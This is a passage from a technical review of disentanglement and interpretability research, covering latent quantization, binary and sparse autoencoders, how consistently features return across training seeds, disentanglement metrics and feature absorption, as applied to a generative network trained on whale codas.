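The features themselves became more consistent only near the start of the list. Wang and colleagues measure this consistency as stability, the average similarity of matched features. On Gemma2-2B, the first features were more stable in the ordered version, but its overall stability was lower than that of both Matryoshka versions. Its advantage over the random-group version disappeared between features 1,024 and 2,048. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, that advantage disappeared at around feature 128, and the fixed-group version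 was more stable than the ordered one. The ordered version again had higher orderedness than both baselines after the first 128 features.

Training on two different text collections lowered both scores by about 0.1 to 0.2. When both collections used the same seed, orderedness was close to 1. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because the later features barely move from their shared starting weights. High agreement can therefore come from features that have learned very little.

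### Latent quantization

Alignment doesn't require an order. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) introduced latent quantization, which moves the encoder's output for each dimension to the nearest of ten values learned for that dimension (its codebook). The decoder therefore receives the same value in many combinations, and its task is simplest if the value means the same thing each time. Strong weight decay, which keeps pushing the weights towards zero, favours such simple solutions. A scrambled code such as the XOR arrangement would need a more complicated decoder.

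They tested this on four sets of images in which every combination of the underlying factors occurs. Their modularity score divides the largest entry in a latent variable's row by the sum of the row, then rescales the result so that a row of equal entries scores 0 and a row with only one nonzero entry scores 1. The bit in the report's first table that controls both vowel length and pitch would score about 0.36 on this measure.

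Average modularity rose from 0.37 for a plain autoencoder to 0.66 with latent quantization, and to 0.77 with weight decay as well. The best earlier method reached 0.59. Adding both to an InfoGAN trained with the Wasserstein distance, a close relative of fiwGAN, raised its modularity from 0.52 to 0.71. Compactness, which measures how close each property is to being held in a single variable, was only 0.50 in both quantized networks, partly because they had twice as many latent variables as properties.

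Hsu and colleagues have no theory of why the method works so well, and acknowledge that it may suit these benchmarks because their factors are discrete and free of noise. Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024) got less favourable results in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, where they reran the method with their own network architecture. The last row shows their alternative, which uses one codebook for all dimensions and adds a penalty for statistical dependence between them.

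| Modularity | Shapes3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent quantization, Hsu and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Latent quantization, rerun by Baykal and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Plain autoencoder in the rerun | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| One codebook with dependence penalty | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

On MPI3D, a set of robot arm images, latent quantization was barely better than a plain autoencoder in the rerun. The ranking also depends on which score is used. On Shapes3D, the alternative had higher modularity, but latent quantization did better on a measure based on predicting the factors (0.91 against 0.86). Discrete codes probably encourage alignment, but the size of the benefit varies a lot with the network and the data.

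### The Binary Autoencoder

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models, using actual bits. The encoder turns a model's internal activations into weighted sums and sets each bit to 1 if its sum is at least zero. The training loss combines terms for reconstruction, the entropy of the bits over a batch of 512 examples, and correlations between bits. Penalising entropy discourages bits that are on for a large share of inputs, a common problem in ordinary sparse autoencoders.

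At four of the five layers tested in two Llama models, this produced more active features than any of the five alternatives. In layer 11 of the smaller model, 5,464 of the 8,192 bits were active, compared with 3,417 features for the alternative with the most. At layer 5, that alternative had more active features (3,531 against 3,012).

The Binary Autoencoder produced more features, but they were not clearer. To score a feature, a language model proposes a meaning from some of the words that activate it, then judges whether other such words fit. At layer 11, an average of 36% of these other words fit for the Binary Autoencoder, compared with 44% for the alternative with 3,417 features. Cho and colleagues suggest that their bits capture complex features that are hard to describe in words. They report that the Binary Autoencoder has the highest average once they remove some of its low-scoring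 features, but removing low scores would raise any method's average.

The entropy term gives every bit the same weight, so the order of the bits should remain arbitrary. One variant imposes an order by combining groups of bits into ordinary binary numbers before decoding. In a group of four, the bits count for 1, 2, 4 and 8 parts out of 15. This reduced the reconstruction error at layer 11 by 40%. The code is now ordered, because a bit's position determines its effect on the number, but it is not aligned, because no bit has a property of its own. For example, all four bits flip when the number rises from 7 to 8.

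### Would unequal bits have fixed meanings?

The entropy penalty favours bits that are rarely on, and these bits can avoid the symmetry of fair bits. Mixing two rare bits by XOR raises their total entropy, so the penalty should favour the unmixed pair. This is an inference from Yeredor's mathematics, not a result from experiments on trained networks.

A designer could go further and give each of fiwGAN's bits a different probability. If bit 0 is on 10% of the time and bit 1 is on 30%, the four codes have probabilities of 63%, 27%, 7% and 3%. No two are equal, so any relabelling of the codes, including swapping the two bits, would change how often each sound occurs. Five bits with probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40% give 32 different code probabilities, so the same argument applies.

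This removes the symmetry between the bits, but probably doesn't give them unique meanings. Bit 0 could carry any property found in 10% of the recordings, or an arbitrary set of sounds that makes up 10% of them, as long as the Q-network can detect it. If no natural property has the right frequency, the bit has to split one or merge several. The index would indicate how often a bit is on, which the designer chose, not how much its property matters.

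### When removing bits helps

Bits could instead be ranked by entropy, since a bit that is almost always off carries little information. In *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Schoots and Cope (2023) tested the effect of removing such bits. They trained 51 pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday images. In each pair, one network turned a photograph into a code of 64 to 512 bits, and the other used the code to pick out that photograph from 3 to 20 candidates. After training, they replaced up to a quarter of the bits with the uninformative value 0.5 and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

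| Bits removed | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Plant leaves | Colorectal tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | +1.6 | +9.4 | +3.0 | −2.0 |
| Random | +2.5 | +4.2 | +2.1 | +3.4 |
| Highest entropy | −4.3 | −16.6 | −18.5 | −7.8 |

The networks did better on handwritten digits without their low-entropy bits. If a bit's importance is how much performance drops when it is removed, those bits had negative importance for the digits, although they carried some information about the photographs. On colorectal tissue, removing the low-entropy bits hurt performance while removing random bits improved it, so the same bits can rank differently on different data.

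The results varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of up to 24 points. Removing bits at random also helped on average, even on CIFAR-10, and Schoots and Cope can't explain why. Removing low-entropy bits helped mainly on the easier tasks with three or five candidates.

The finding suggests a possible drawback of codes with unequal bits. A bit that carries a rare property exactly must have low entropy, and such bits may be less reliable on unfamiliar data. Whether this applies to very short codes is unknown. Schoots and Cope left out codes of 8, 16 and 32 bits because all their bits had entropies above 0.8.

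## Whether a property returns to a single latent variable after retraining

When we retrain a network, a property may move to another index. This is harmless if a single variable always carries the property, because an investigator can look for it again. But if training sometimes concentrates the property in one variable and sometimes spreads it over several, "Bit 1 controls the number of clicks" would describe one training run and would be little evidence about the recordings or the method.

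The symmetry argument doesn't determine the probability $p$ that a run concentrates the property in a single bit. Estimating $p$ takes many runs, and the whale study compared only two networks, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of network, whose latent variables are continuous.

### How to compare two runs

Since indices are arbitrary, we have to match the latent variables of two runs before comparing them. We compute the similarity between every variable in run A and every variable in run B, then pair them one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average over the $n$ pairs:

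$$\text{agreement}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|s(a_i,b_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Here $s$ is the similarity and $\pi$ is a way of pairing the variables. We take the absolute value of $s$ because a second run may encode the same property in reverse. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every pairing. For fiwGAN, we could run the Q-networks from both runs on the same recordings and use the correlations between their outputs as similarities.

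The table gives invented similarities for two runs with three variables each.

| | B0 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A1 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| A2 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Comparing variables with the same index gives an average of 0.12. The best one-to-one pairing matches A0 with B1, A1 with B2 and A2 with B0, and gives 0.77. If we instead match each variable in run A to the most similar variable in run B, allowing repeats, A1 and A2 both match B0 and the average rises to 0.81. With a threshold of 0.7, two of the three variables have a counterpart under one-to-one pairing, and all three do when repeats are allowed.

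The average also hides whether each variable has one counterpart or several, which matters most here. A0 has one clear counterpart in run B, so the information it carries has only moved to a different variable. A1 resembles both B0 and B2, which suggests that the information it carries is split between two variables in run B.

With bits, correlations can miss such spreading altogether. If run A has the bits $a$ and $b$ and run B has the XOR code described earlier, $b$ correlates with neither of run B's bits, although the two together determine it. So when no single bit in run B matches $b$, the property may still be encoded across several bits. To find out, we would have to try predicting $b$ from combinations of run B's bits.

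### How much the seed matters in image networks

In the largest experiment on this question, Locatello and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders. They used six training methods, each at six strengths of regularisation (the part of the objective meant to encourage disentanglement), on seven image datasets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. They then scored the networks with six disentanglement metrics, using known labels such as position and shape.

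They then tested how well the training choices predict the scores. The method alone explained 37% of the variance on average, and adding the regularisation strength raised this to 59%. They attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed. In many cases, a run with a poor setting and a good seed scored higher than a run with a good setting and a bad seed.

If retraining only changed the order of the variables, the seed would hardly affect these scores, because the metrics ignore order. The result is therefore good evidence that retraining can also change how cleanly the variables separate the properties. It doesn't show how often a particular property keeps its own variable, since the scores combine all properties. Some of the variation comes from the metrics themselves. The networks were older autoencoders trained on simple images, so the 41% may not hold for a fiwGAN.

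Without labels, it is hard to tell a good run from a bad one. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between disentanglement and measures that can be computed without labels, such as reconstruction error. Choosing settings on one dataset and using them on another didn't help much either. A setting chosen with one seed did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and metric stayed the same, but in only 54.9% when both were picked again at random.

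Researchers still publish results from single runs. Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, trained every model with ten seeds but, for each of two model families, reported only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. In the reported runs of one family, two variables carried vertical position, and one variable carried both shape and scale. The other nine seeds could have shown how often this happens. Shi acknowledges that the results describe the best case, not the expected one. Shi attributes the markedly different encoding patterns of the two families to their different seeds, but the families also used different regularisation strengths, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

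Reporting the best run is especially misleading when researchers choose it because its result is the clearest. If a property gets its own variable in one run out of five on average, ten runs will include at least one such run 89% of the time.

### Choosing a run by its agreement with others

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed a way to choose good runs without labels. They compare each network with others trained the same way from different random seeds, and prefer the one that agrees best with the rest. The method assumes that disentangled networks resemble one another more than entangled networks do.

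Each variable's score is the square of its largest similarity to a variable in the other network, divided by the sum of all its similarities. The score for a comparison is the average over the variables of both networks, excluding those that carry almost no information. In the invented example, A0 scores 0.95² / 1.10 = 0.82, while A1 scores 0.75² / 1.50 = 0.38 because it resembles two variables. The comparison scores 0.56, well below the matched average of 0.77. Resembling several variables therefore lowers this score, but has little effect on the matched average. A network's final score is the median over its comparisons.

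Duan and colleagues tested the method on 5,400 networks, many of them released by Locatello and colleagues. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four metrics that use labels, and 0.60 when they also compared networks across different settings. Those four metrics correlated with one another at 0.67 on average, so the ranking based on agreement between runs matched them nearly as well as they matched one another. Five comparisons per network were enough for a reasonable ranking.

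The assumption has some theoretical support for variational autoencoders. Duan and colleagues cite a theory that training pushes the decoder to behave locally like principal component analysis, which separates factors by how much they change the image. If each factor changes the image by a different amount, every successful run should find the same factors, up to order and sign. It isn't clear that the theory applies to a GAN such as fiwGAN.

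Agreement can also be high when every run finds the same wrong solution. Suppose loudness and pitch vary equally, and louder calls tend to be higher in pitch. The principal components are then the sum and the difference of loudness and pitch. A network whose latent variables follow these components would find the same two mixtures with every seed and score very well, although each variable would change both loudness and pitch. Duan and colleagues would probably accept this as one of several valid descriptions, since their method doesn't assume a single correct set of factors. But the agreement wouldn't show that the variables match the properties an investigator cares about.

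A disentangled network can also score badly if all the others are entangled, because its latent variables don't match theirs. Duan and colleagues call this the herd effect, and they also warn that networks that learn only some of the factors often score higher than networks that learn them all.

### Which features of sparse autoencoders return

Sparse autoencoders allow a more detailed test, because researchers can follow thousands of individual features from run to run. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually measure how similar two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

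*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the random seed, based on two seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found much less consistency. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. In a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

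Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a feature that is easy to interpret may still not return after retraining. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that researchers can achieve much better agreement and should report it routinely. They also used Pythia-160M, with TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ most active features for each input. The average similarity of matched features reached 0.80, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. However, they chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to what is achievable than to what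 a typical user would get.

The most informative study is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), because it used 96 runs. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on a layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as returning in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature returned in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features returned in at least 95% of runs, while 10% returned in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable features, but the share levelled off at about 8%.

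The unstable features were more than noise, because together they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Each run divided that region into different features. This resembles the linear autoencoder described earlier, which finds the right plane but can settle on any axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 returned almost every time, and the 20 about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

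Many features return as single latent variables after retraining, but others return only as a group, so reading one member of the group gives a different result than before. Removing a set of stable features also damaged reconstruction more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which fired less often.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic explanations of the features could still score highly, so stability is worth measuring separately from readability.

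### Why the published rates differ

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M for each of three values of $k$. The share of features with a match in both other runs was 64% with $k=64$, 56% with $k=128$ and 3% with $k=256$. Features that never fired explain part of the drop, but only about 16% of active features were stable at $k=256$.

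The table collects results for TopK autoencoders, except where it names another type. All cosines are at least 0.7.

| Study | Model and autoencoder | What the result measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
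| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 features | Average decoder similarity, no threshold | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, k = 64 | Decoder match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, ReLU with L1 penalty | Decoder match in at least 95% of other runs | 76% to 81% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 features, k = 64 | Decoder match in both other runs | 64% |

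Average similarity gives partial credit to poor matches, which a threshold excludes, so an average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of features are shared. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore uses three measures for the same networks: the average best similarity, the share of features above 0.7, and the stricter standard of Paulo and Belrose. The one-to-one rule seems to matter less in practice than in the invented example. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same results without it, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

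Agreement also depends on the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls with more features or a larger $k$ and rises with longer training. They also found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which discourages activity without fixing the number of active features, agree better than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues got similar results, although their L1 version reconstructed the activations less accurately. Song and colleagues instead found better agreement with TopK. Their L1 autoencoders had many rarely active features that matched poorly, which may explain part of the conflict.

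Researchers also mean different things by an independent run. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examined a method whose reported stability came from starting every run with the same decoder directions, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began. With different random starts, the method's features ended about 0.35 apart in cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), compared with 0.17 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. High agreement therefore shows that training leads to a common solution only if the runs start with different decoder directions.

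Cosine similarity can also be misleading because a language model's activations often lie far from zero in a common direction, which makes unrelated vectors look alike. In one model, subtracting the mean activation reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.36 to almost zero.

The studies in the table changed the starting weights but kept the data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes features easier to match. Retraining with a new data order could give lower rates, and a new fiwGAN run would normally also draw new codes and noise.

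Low agreement between training runs can also exaggerate how unstable the features are. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 features on artificial data with 80 true features. The best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77 because they used their spare features differently.

### Whether matched features have the same effect

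Features with similar directions don't necessarily have similar effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image-recognition models by removing a feature and, separately, its match from another run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two resulting changes in the model's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original feature.

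Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an autoencoder with random decoder directions, so the passes were not due to chance. However, one-to-one matching pairs every feature, even those with no real counterpart.

The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is much too lenient for this purpose. Even if two features are active in the same places and in the same proportions, a cosine of 0.7 leaves a squared error of at least 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 in the layer where they act, which is twice Li's limit. A rule requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 predicted the outcome correctly for at least 96.6% of pairs in each setting. Some features that count as "shared" in the literature would probably fail a test of what they do.

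Such a test is easier with generators because their latent variables are inputs. To compare two whale networks, we can directly measure how each bit affects the number of clicks. We need matching only to compare the rest of the code.

### What two trained networks can establish

Suppose each network independently has probability $p$ of concentrating a property in a single variable. Two networks would then both do so with probability $p^2$, which is a quarter even when $p=0.5$. Seeing this in two out of two networks rules out only values of $p$ below about 0.22 at the 95% confidence level. Five out of five would rule out values below 0.55, and it would take 29 out of 29 to rule out values below 0.9.

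In the GPT-2 results, a feature had a match in one other run about 75% of the time, and 52% of features returned in at least 95% of runs. These stable features therefore make up only about two thirds of the features that match between two runs. The remaining third return less reliably, but comparing only two runs can't distinguish them from the stable ones. These proportions may not hold for a five-bit code, but comparing only two runs could still make an unreliable match look stable.

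The two whale networks provide even less evidence than two ordinary repetitions would, because they also differed in code length. A failure to replicate the result in a third network would not be surprising.

A better estimate of $p$ seems feasible, since training ten more five-bit networks at about three days each would take a month on one graphics card. Investigators would need to decide beforehand what share of the effect a bit must carry to count as the main carrier, and then report every run. They should also test each property separately, because how often features of the same autoencoder return after retraining ranges from almost always to almost never.

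## What it means when a second bit affects the same property

In both whale networks, a second bit also affects the number of clicks. In the five-bit network it is bit 3, which Beguš and colleagues assign to acoustic regularity, and in the six-bit network it is bit 4. They call this entanglement, which names the pattern without explaining it. There are at least five possible explanations, and each suggests a test:

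1. The property has more values than one bit can hold. The second bit should then make distinctions that the main bit leaves open, like the second digit of a binary number.
2. The property is correlated with another one in the recordings. Leakage should then shrink if we retrain the network on recordings in which the two vary independently.
3. The code mixes the bits, as the XOR code does. The effect of one bit should then depend on the setting of the other, and some re-encoding should put the property on a single bit.
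4. Training is unfinished. Leakage should then shrink as training continues.
5. The measuring tool responds to something else. The second bit's effect should then disappear when people count the clicks themselves.

Several of these can be true at once, and the usual experiments and scores are poor at telling them apart.

### Copy, OR and XOR

Suppose two fair, independent bits, $a$ and $b$, completely determine a property $Y$. The table shows, in bits, how much information each bit gives about $Y$ under four rules.

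| Rule for Y | From a alone | From b alone | From both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y is 1 if a or b is on (OR) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Y is 1 if a and b differ (XOR) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y is the binary number ab, from 0 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the OR case, $Y$ is 1 for three of the four codes, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If $a$ is on, $Y$ must be 1, so no uncertainty remains. If $a$ is off, $Y$ equals $b$, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so $a$ provides 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits of information about $Y$.

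The separate figures for OR add up to 0.62, so 0.19 bits of information can be found only by reading both bits together. This is true of all the information in the XOR case and none in the binary number case, where each bit contributes its own digit. When the bits are independent, the joint information is at least the sum of the separate figures, so the difference measures how much a bit-by-bit test misses.

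Holding the other bit at zero, as Beguš and colleagues did, causes a different problem. Starting from the code 00, turning on either bit changes $Y$ from 0 to 1 under both OR and XOR. The two rules differ only at 11, which this experiment never generates. If $Y$ is 1 only when both bits are on (AND), neither bit has any effect from 00, and the experimenter would conclude that neither controls $Y$. What the experiment leaves out is the interaction:

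$$Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)-Y(0,1)+Y(0,0)$$

This is 0 if the effects of the two bits simply add up, −1 for OR, −2 for XOR and 1 for AND. Measuring its first term requires turning on both bits. The whale experiment covers at most six of the 32 codes: the one with every bit off and the five with a single bit on. So it can't measure an interaction between bits, however many noise vectors it uses.

### Scores for spread

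The mutual information gap measures how far the most informative latent variable is ahead of the next one. For a single property, it is

$$\text{gap}(Y)=\frac{I(b_{\text{best}};Y)-I(b_{\text{next}};Y)}{H(Y)}$$

where $I$ is the information that a latent variable gives about $Y$, and $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$. The published score averages this over all properties, as Locatello and colleagues explain.

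The gap is 1 when $Y$ copies $a$, and 0 for OR, XOR and the binary number. A gap of 0 can therefore mean either that two bits share the property in an orderly way or that neither bit reveals it by itself. The gap also doesn't depend on any variable after the second. If five code bits give 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 bits of information about a property, the gap is the same as if they gave 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.

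Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed scores that take the whole code into account. They train a model to predict each property from the code and record how important each latent variable is for the prediction. Completeness is the column score $C_j$ defined at the start, calculated from these importances, and disentanglement is the row score $D_i$. The overall disentanglement score is

$$D=\sum_i \rho_i D_i$$

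where $\rho_i$ is variable $i$'s share of all the importance in the table. A variable that hardly helps to predict anything therefore hardly affects the score.

Disentanglement, by design, does not measure whether bits share a property. If $a$ and $b$ jointly control $Y$ and nothing else, both get a perfect score. Completeness is lower when bits share a property, but it also depends on the length of the code. In the OR case, it is 0 for a two-bit code. Adding three irrelevant bits raises it to 1 − log 2 / log 5 = 0.57, although $a$ and $b$ still share $Y$ equally.

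With XOR, the completeness score depends on the prediction model. A linear model gives both bits zero weight, so there are no importances to rescale. A single decision tree can learn the rule by splitting on $a$, which removes no error, and then on $b$, which removes all of it. A common measure of a variable's importance is how much error its splits remove, so $b$ gets all the importance and completeness is 1. In a forest where half the trees split on $a$ first and half on $b$ first, the two bits are equally important and completeness is 0.

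Locatello and colleagues found that disentanglement scores also differ systematically in practice, partly because they are based on different definitions of disentanglement and partly because they use different estimates of the underlying table. For a code of five bits, it seems better to publish the table itself, along with the joint information for each pair of bits.

### Correlated properties

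People's foot length and height are correlated, although we can easily imagine changing one without the other. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) use this example in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* to explain why correlation makes a network less likely to learn a code that represents each property separately.

The same problem can arise with bits. Suppose half of all codas have many clicks and half have a high pitch, and the two properties match (many and high, or few and low) in 80% of codas. If each property has its own independent bit, they match in only 50% of the generated codas, and the discriminator can exploit the difference. The generator could instead let bit 1 switch both properties and bit 2 control how often they match. They could always match when bit 2 is off and match 60% of the time when it is on, with the noise deciding which codas are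 exceptions. The average is then 80%. Both bits now affect pitch, and the generator imitates the recordings better than it would with a separate bit for each property.

Träuble and colleagues prove a general version of this for continuous latent variables. They assume that the model's latent variables are independent, the true properties are not, and a smooth, reversible function can turn the distribution of the properties into that of the latent variables. A model can then match the distribution of the data perfectly only if its latent variables are entangled. In a disentangled model, each property depends on its own latent variable, so independent latent variables produce independent properties, and the model generates some combinations more often than they occur in the data.

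The impossibility theorem described earlier shows only that a tidy code fits the data no better than many entangled ones, whereas here the tidy code fits worse. The proof of this stronger result doesn't strictly cover fiwGAN, which has a binary code and a different objective. But fiwGAN's bits are also independent, and its discriminator also penalises unrealistic combinations, so training probably favours entangled codes there too.

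To test how strong the effect is, Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 variational autoencoders without labels on images in which one pair of properties was correlated to varying degrees. They linked properties to latent variables, weighted each link by importance, and removed links below a threshold that they gradually raised. Their entanglement score for two properties is the highest threshold at which shared latent variables still connect them, so a higher score means more sharing.

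| Correlated pair | Score with strongest correlation | Score without correlation | Typical score of other pairs, strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect was large for size and viewing angle but much smaller for the other two pairs. Even for size and angle, the score fell to 0.13 with the weakest correlation tested, so a slight correlation doesn't necessarily cause much leakage. When the correlation was strong, one latent variable typically changed both properties along the main trend, and another changed them against it. Standard disentanglement scores, calculated over all properties, didn't reveal the problem.

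Using 100 labelled images, a linear correction to the two entangled variables reduced the score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one property, without identifying that property, often produced perfect disentanglement scores. Both remedies require someone to know or control the properties that matter, which is difficult with whale calls.

A similar problem occurs in sparse autoencoders. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with fewer features than the data merges parts of correlated features, and that the merging gets worse as the autoencoder gets narrower. fiwGAN's five-bit code is extremely narrow, but this merging comes from the reconstruction loss, which fiwGAN doesn't have.

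*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Stronger correlations between these features improved the reconstruction of the data but slightly reduced how well the learned features detected the true ones. The best autoencoders, which had 4,096 features, reached an F1 score of only about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. Simple classifiers trained with labels reached 0.97. The true features were linear directions, as sparse autoencoders assume, so the shortfall came from the autoencoders and their training.

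### Feature absorption

A specific feature can also take over some of a general feature's cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption*, a study of how the language model Gemma-2-2B represents the first letters of words. One sparse autoencoder feature seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was inactive on the word "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead.

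Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to identify the first letter. The effect was no longer significant when the "starts with S" direction was subtracted from the feature first, so the "short" feature also carried the information that the word starts with S. Its direction overlapped only slightly with "starts with S", but it was about five times as active as the general feature would normally be, which made up for the small overlap.

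Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and attribute it to the pressure for sparsity. In their simplest example, a general feature is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. If the autoencoder has one latent that matches each feature, an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 latents are active per input. The average drops to 0.25 if the general latent switches off whenever the specific one is on, and the specific one adds both features' directions to the reconstruction. Both solutions reconstruct the data perfectly, but training led to the sparser one. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them all.

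Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a general feature divides into recognisable parts. For example, one autoencoder had separate features for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, which an investigator can find and combine. With absorption, the general feature looks complete but has what *Tree SAE* (2026) calls "blind spots", which are hard to predict from the feature's apparent meaning.

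Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature is inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. Their method also relies on removing features, which stops working after layer 17, where the model has moved the letter information to another position in the text. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later measure that avoids this problem by calculating each feature's contribution to a classifier directly.

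Longer training probably won't solve the problem. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), separate features for a general and a specific concept are generally unstable, while absorption makes them mutually exclusive and therefore stable. A feature could then reappear reliably after retraining and still miss the same cases.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one general direction (fruit) replaces several specific ones (apple, banana, pear). Suppose $k$ specific features are active, each differs from the general direction by an amount $\alpha$, and each active feature costs $\lambda$. Coding them separately costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using only the general direction costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2k$. The general direction is cheaper when

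$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2=0.5$, the threshold is 1 for two active features and 0.625 for five, so sharing becomes the better option at a lower value when more features are active at once. The formula compares only the two extremes, but trained autoencoders can also mix them. On artificial data, autoencoders switched roughly where the formula predicts in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues found that adding either the general direction or a specific one to the activations of Pythia-160M raised the model's preference for the general category by the same median amount. They conclude that the effect belongs to the whole family of directions, not to one general feature.

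Sparsity can't explain leakage in fiwGAN, because each bit is on in half of all training codes and training doesn't reward turning it off. The eight-word speech network produced *suit* with its supposed [s] bit off, which looks like absorption but must have a cause other than sparsity. True absorption is more likely in the Binary Autoencoder, because its training penalises entropy. A bit's entropy falls from 0.81 to 0.72 if it is on for 20% of inputs instead of 25%.

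### Why bit 3 affects the number of clicks

It isn't obvious that bit 3 should count as a second carrier. In the preprint by Beguš and colleagues, raising bit 3 by one unit at settings of 1 and above removes 0.038 clicks on average, while bits 0, 2 and 4 each remove between 0.082 and 0.087. Measured against no change, bit 3 therefore has the smallest effect of all five bits. It stands out only because bits 0, 2 and 4 have nearly the same effect as one another. If that shared effect is what any high setting does to a coda, bit 3 adds clicks relative to that baseline.

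The number of values a property can take doesn't fully explain why a second bit affects it. The training codas have four or five clicks, so one fair bit could encode the click count if the two groups were equally common. If three quarters of the codas had five clicks, two fair bits could reproduce that proportion exactly with an OR rule, giving five clicks whenever either bit is 1, while a single bit could do so only in combination with the noise. Beguš and colleagues don't give the proportions, so an unequal split may still be the reason for the second bit's effect.

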